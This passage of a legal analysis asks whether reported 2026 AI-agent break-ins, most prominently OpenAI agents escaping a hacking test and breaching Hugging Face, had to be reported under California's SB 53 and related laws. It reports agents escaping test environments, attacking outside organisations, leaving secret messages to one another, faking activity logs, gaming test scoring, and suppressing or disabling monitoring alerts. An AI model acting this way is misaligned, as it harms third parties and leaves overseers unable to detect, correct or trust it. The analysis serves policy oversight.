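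- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The autonomy condition affects reporting only through the materialised-risk and deception tests, which both refer to "catastrophic risk", a term whose definition includes the condition. An unsupervised cyberattack can therefore meet the condition without being reportable, if nobody is hurt, no catastrophic risk materialises and the model doesn't deceive its developer.

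The injury tests produce some odd results because they require only one victim, and the injury needn't be serious. If an escaped model turned off the lights in a warehouse and a worker broke a finger in the dark, the developer would have to report the incident. If the same model destroyed $900 million worth of data but hurt nobody, the loss-of-control test wouldn't apply, and the damage would be below the $1 billion harm threshold.

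Every frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days after "discovering" an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the developer would still have to report the incident to OES within the 15 days.

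Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that one has. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Under California's wording, a company that strongly suspected an incident could argue that it was still investigating and hadn't yet discovered one.

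None of these states sets a reporting deadline for an incident the developer hasn't noticed. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI noticed its agents' July attack only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted.

### What happened in the three break-ins

#### Hugging Face

The attack began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). They were running with reduced guardrails because OpenAI believed the test environment was isolated, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts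 AI models and data.

California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that it lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and also found that about 700 agents took part.

OpenAI's own account leaves little doubt that the AI acted autonomously. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company as saying that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's staff had set up the test, but they hadn't chosen Hugging Face as a target or approved the steps. The company's monitoring also probably doesn't count as "meaningful" oversight, since it missed an attack that lasted for days.

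The damage seems to have been small. *The Courtesy Regime*, a commentary by harmoniousdiscourse that relays Hugging Face's account, says the intruder read 136 secret keys and an internal database but broke nothing. The only customer data it touched were five datasets connected to the test. Replacing keys and investigating a breach cost money, but nothing suggests the total is anywhere near $1 billion, and no injuries have been reported.

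#### Anthropic's three breaches

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their testing environments. Whether they broke out or the tests were misconfigured affects whether Anthropic lost control. A model that escapes is evading its developer, but a model whose test is accidentally connected to the real internet may just be attacking what it takes to be its assigned target.

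#### Australian government data

The third event is less well documented. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK. The news site's summary of the complaint doesn't say how much data the models accessed or whether anyone was supervising them. Even if the models had reached patient records held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, exposing those records would be a serious breach of privacy but not a bodily injury.

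The table shows how the four tests probably apply.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Australian government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No known injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Materialised risk | Only on a broad reading | Only on a broad reading | Doubtful even on a broad reading |
| Loss of control | Control lost, but no known injury | Control arguably lost, but no known injury | No known injury |
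| Deception | Arguable | No known deception | Too little is known |

### Why loss of control wasn't enough

The weights test mainly concerns people who steal or tamper with a model, whereas in these cases the model itself broke in. The test could apply to one allegation in California's complaint, that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. If those systems stored model weights, the access might count as unauthorised. But without an injury, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report it on that ground.

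Loss of control fits the facts much better. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. None is known to have hurt anyone, so a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any of those incidents under this test.

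Legislators narrowed these tests late in the process. One concession to SB 53's opponents, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The day after Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California had limited the reporting of hacking incidents to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill still covered potential harm. New York then dropped its broader test when it adopted California's text.

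Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every surprising result could discourage them from looking for problems. That is a reason to require reports only when an incident causes harm, but it is much weaker once a model has entered another company's systems, because the test has then affected people who never agreed to take part.

### When does a catastrophic risk materialise?

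The materialised-risk test has two plausible readings. On the strict reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, so the casualties or property loss must reach the harm threshold. On the broad reading, the risk materialises when the dangerous conduct causes some harm, even if that harm is far smaller than it could have been.

The strict reading is closer to ordinary English. If a town is at risk of a flood that would destroy a thousand homes, and the river floods one cellar, most people wouldn't say the risk had materialised. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, so harm of that size seems necessary for the risk to materialise. The deception test also shows that the drafters knew how to cover a mere increase in risk when they wanted to. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary, shortens the test to "a materialization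 of catastrophic risks", which fits the strict reading more easily than the full wording does.

However, the strict reading makes the words "harm resulting from" redundant, because materialisation would already mean mass casualties or enormous damage. The broad reading gives those words a purpose, because the conduct materialises first and harm of any size follows.

The broad reading also fits the purpose of the reporting system better. The legislature wanted reports to keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". If 51 people had died, the authorities would probably already know by the time a report arrived 15 days later. Committee staff described the system as a way to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Their example of an incident requiring an immediate call to law enforcement was a developer detecting that its model had helped to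 make a bioweapon. On the strict reading, that discovery wouldn't meet the materialised-risk test until someone used the weapon and hurt enough people.

A court could reasonably choose either reading, but the strict one seems slightly more likely because it follows the definition closely. The list of concessions doesn't settle which is right, since "actually result in harm" could mean harm of any size.

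Even on the broad reading, the attack on Hugging Face would count only if the attorney general could show that the agents had posed a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophic harm. Attorney General Rob Bonta has called the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that doesn't mean $1 billion in losses was foreseeable. He could point out that agents able to break into one technology company undetected could have gone on to attack others. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no reason to cause widespread damage.

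Harm would be the easier part to prove. SB 53 doesn't define "harm", and the exposure of secret keys and the cost of replacing them would probably qualify. The Anthropic breaches raise the same issues. The Australian case is weaker because reading some government data doesn't obviously show an ability to cause a catastrophe.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The best argument that OpenAI should have reported the July attack is based on the deception test, because that test requires no injury or damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique, and logs are one of a developer's main monitoring tools.

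The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. It applies only to SB 53's deception test, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local describes it more broadly, saying the reporting duty covers incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to get its models to lie to the company. OpenAI could respond that avoiding detection is part of hacking, so a hacking test naturally elicits it. But in such a test the model is supposed to evade the target's defenders, not its own developer.

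A better defence is that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, not to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. But the statute doesn't clearly require a particular motive, and a false log could mislead the people monitoring the agents even if the agents faked it only to get a better score.

The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. Hundreds of agents working together against a real company, some of them falsifying records, looks like a material increase over the risk developers knew about in 2025. A sceptic could argue that the attack did little damage and that the agents showed no sign of trying to do more. The case for reporting seems at least as strong, because the test concerns what the deception showed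 about future risk, not how much harm it caused.

State officials may not have had this evidence when they reached their view, because they spoke publicly on August 10 and METR didn't publish its findings until August 26. If OpenAI learned of a reportable deception only from METR's report, its 15-day reporting deadline would have been September 10. If its own staff had found the false logs in July, the deadline would have been earlier. METR's investigation can't show when OpenAI knew, because it covered only June 26 to July 13, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company detected and handled the problem.

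OpenAI disclosed another incident in October that might have to be reported. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) relays Bonta's account that agents OpenAI was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Those agents were apparently doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would be hard to invoke. Suppressing alerts comes close to deception because it leaves staff believing that nothing is wrong, though disabling a monitor isn't necessarily deceptive.

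### Did any developer file a report?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic filed a critical safety incident report about these events. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Its article doesn't say which of the four tests he considered. An OES spokesperson later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

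That is true, but whether this incident was reportable is a harder question. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack against someone else, whereas in an ordinary security breach at an AI company, a criminal might steal customers' passwords.

Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, which links to the reporting portal, invites confidential reports from developers and the public. Hugging Face could therefore have filed its own report of the attack, though OES is only required to review developers' reports. The office's first annual summary, due on January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. A total of zero would show that nobody filed, but not whether the law required anyone to file.

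Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for reporting when it passed. If so, a lack of reports in the law's first months would be unsurprising, but it would make the reporting system hard to test.

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack before the state reporting deadlines would have passed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on July 20 and announced this the next day. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it in California and until about July 23 under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois.

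Voluntary disclosure worked less well for other events. Mission Local writes that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, and that the incident was undisclosed until Reuters revealed it in September. Lecher (2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI hadn't given detailed information on dozens of other incidents, in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

### California's lawsuit uses older laws

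Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. News accounts describe two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one under public nuisance law, but don't mention a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents access other organisations' systems without permission. It is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

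These laws have no casualty or damage threshold like SB 53's, which is partly why they suit an attack that caused little physical harm. They also let the state act on misleading statements. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes an allegation that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Alabama, which isn't among the three states with a frontier AI law, is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection laws.

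But a lawsuit comes much later than an incident report. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena in October, months after the attack. OpenAI says the case singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### SB 1047 would have required more reports

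SB 1047, as enrolled by the California Legislature, used a wider test. It defines an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of four kinds of event. Two closely match the Hugging Face attack: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The other two concern the theft, misuse or escape of model weights, and the unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

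This test did not require anyone to be hurt. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general after learning of the incident, or after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it had happened. A report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due by about July 23. The deadline could have been earlier if the irregular activity that OpenAI acknowledges detecting in May supported such a belief.

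Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting duty, but OpenAI would have had a good argument that the attack did not increase the risk of critical harm, as the bill required, because it may only have revealed an existing risk. The attorney general could have replied that failed controls left powerful agents loose on the internet, which made serious harm more likely for as long as the attack lasted. SB 53's deception test avoids this problem because it covers conduct that "demonstrates" increased risk.

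Anthropic's breaches could also have qualified if a badly configured test counts as a critical failure of controls. The Australian case is harder to judge because, although the agents may have acted without a request, the state would still have needed to show that access to some government data made a critical harm more likely. That requirement would probably have kept many of OpenAI's 80 episodes outside the bill too.

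SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases wouldn't have stopped the July test, because the ban didn't apply to the reasonable evaluation of a model. The bill's other duties might have made the attack less likely. For example, developers would have needed to protect their models against misuse and be able to shut them down promptly. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill could also have led to mandatory audits and further measures against loss of control.

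### Proposals for a lower threshold

OpenAI proposed a way to identify serious cyber incidents that doesn't depend on casualties or financial losses. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". According to Engadget, OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

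The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits that description. Anthropic's breaches and the Australian case probably do too, if the models got past security controls and reached confidential information. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, and the published wording doesn't include a duty to report. Legislators would have to add one, or the state might still learn of an incident only when a company chose to disclose it. (Engadget also says OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024, but the bill before legislators that year was SB 1047. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom didn't mention SB 53 by name.)

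A bill in Congress known as FRONTIER would go further. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident don't require harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under an earlier federal proposal.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its summary doesn't propose a specific threshold. Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the three state laws, responded to the July attack by asking AI companies to agree on a common pace of development and let outsiders verify it. They presented this as a supplement to government action, but it wouldn't change what developers must report.

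Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to change the definition without a recommendation from that review.

A lower threshold would also give OES more work. If every loss of control were reportable, OpenAI alone might have filed more than 80 reports, many about minor events. Limiting the duty to cases where a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission would exclude most harmless test failures and still cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The developer would also not have to estimate, within days, whether the attack could have killed 50 people or cost $1 billion.
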